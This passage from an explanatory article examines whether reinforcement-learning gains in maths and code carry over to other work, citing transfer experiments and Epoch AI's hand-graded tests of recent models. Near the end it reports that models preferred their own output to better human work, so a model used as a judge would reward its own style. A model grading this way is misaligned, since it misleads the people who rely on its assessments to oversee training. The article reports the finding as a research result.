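Toner's second question is about tasks that developers don't train on directly. She expected some general habits to carry over from maths and code, such as noticing a mistake and going back, or splitting a problem into parts. But developers rarely publish enough detail to test this. OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, isn't clear evidence of such transfer, because OpenAI also trained it with reinforcement learning on browsing tasks.

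Aggarwal and colleagues trained a policy only on maths problems, and its score on university-level physics rose from 15.6 to 18.8 percent, compared with the gain of 8 points on maths competitions. In the experiment with complicated answers, the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA Diamond rose from 18.1 to 43.6 percent. Guessing among four options would score 25 percent, so the untrained model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and some of the gain probably isn't new scientific skill.

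Training on multiple-choice questions about the same subjects transferred less well, bringing the score on GPQA Diamond only to 29.3 percent even though that test is itself multiple-choice. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that a model can work backwards from the options, so it learns less about deriving an answer. This is good evidence that the format of the training problems affects how much a model learns from them.

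Outside maths and science, the gains are smaller or missing. One stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, for example, improved its maths far more than its ability to follow instructions or answer general requests. Training with an unreliable verifier can also damage unrelated skills. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Cai, Wang and colleagues in which a small Llama model's score on school science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9 percent after training with uncorrected verifier errors.

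### Work that people have to grade

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models much more open-ended tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

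The same test also gives reason to doubt that skill on automatically graded tasks determines skill on other work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, but Astra averaged 65 percent on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2. The difference could come from how the two companies train their models for tasks without an answer key, or from how well each model suits Epoch AI's particular work.

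Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Epoch AI's results are consistent with a gap, but one round of testing can't show whether it is growing. The gap could grow even while open-ended work improves, and METR's results from the same month show models getting better at tasks that are hard to score. In Epoch AI's test, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

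Toner guessed that developers would learn to grade some new areas automatically, but that these would cover only a small share of what people want from AI. She expected enough skill to carry over from the graded areas that a few hundred or a few thousand hand-picked examples would produce excellent results in many others. Models in late 2026 are useful for far more than maths and code, which is consistent with this. But Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A judge with that preference would reward the model being trained for the kind of work it already produces, which is a serious problem for any method that uses models to grade what people can't easily check.
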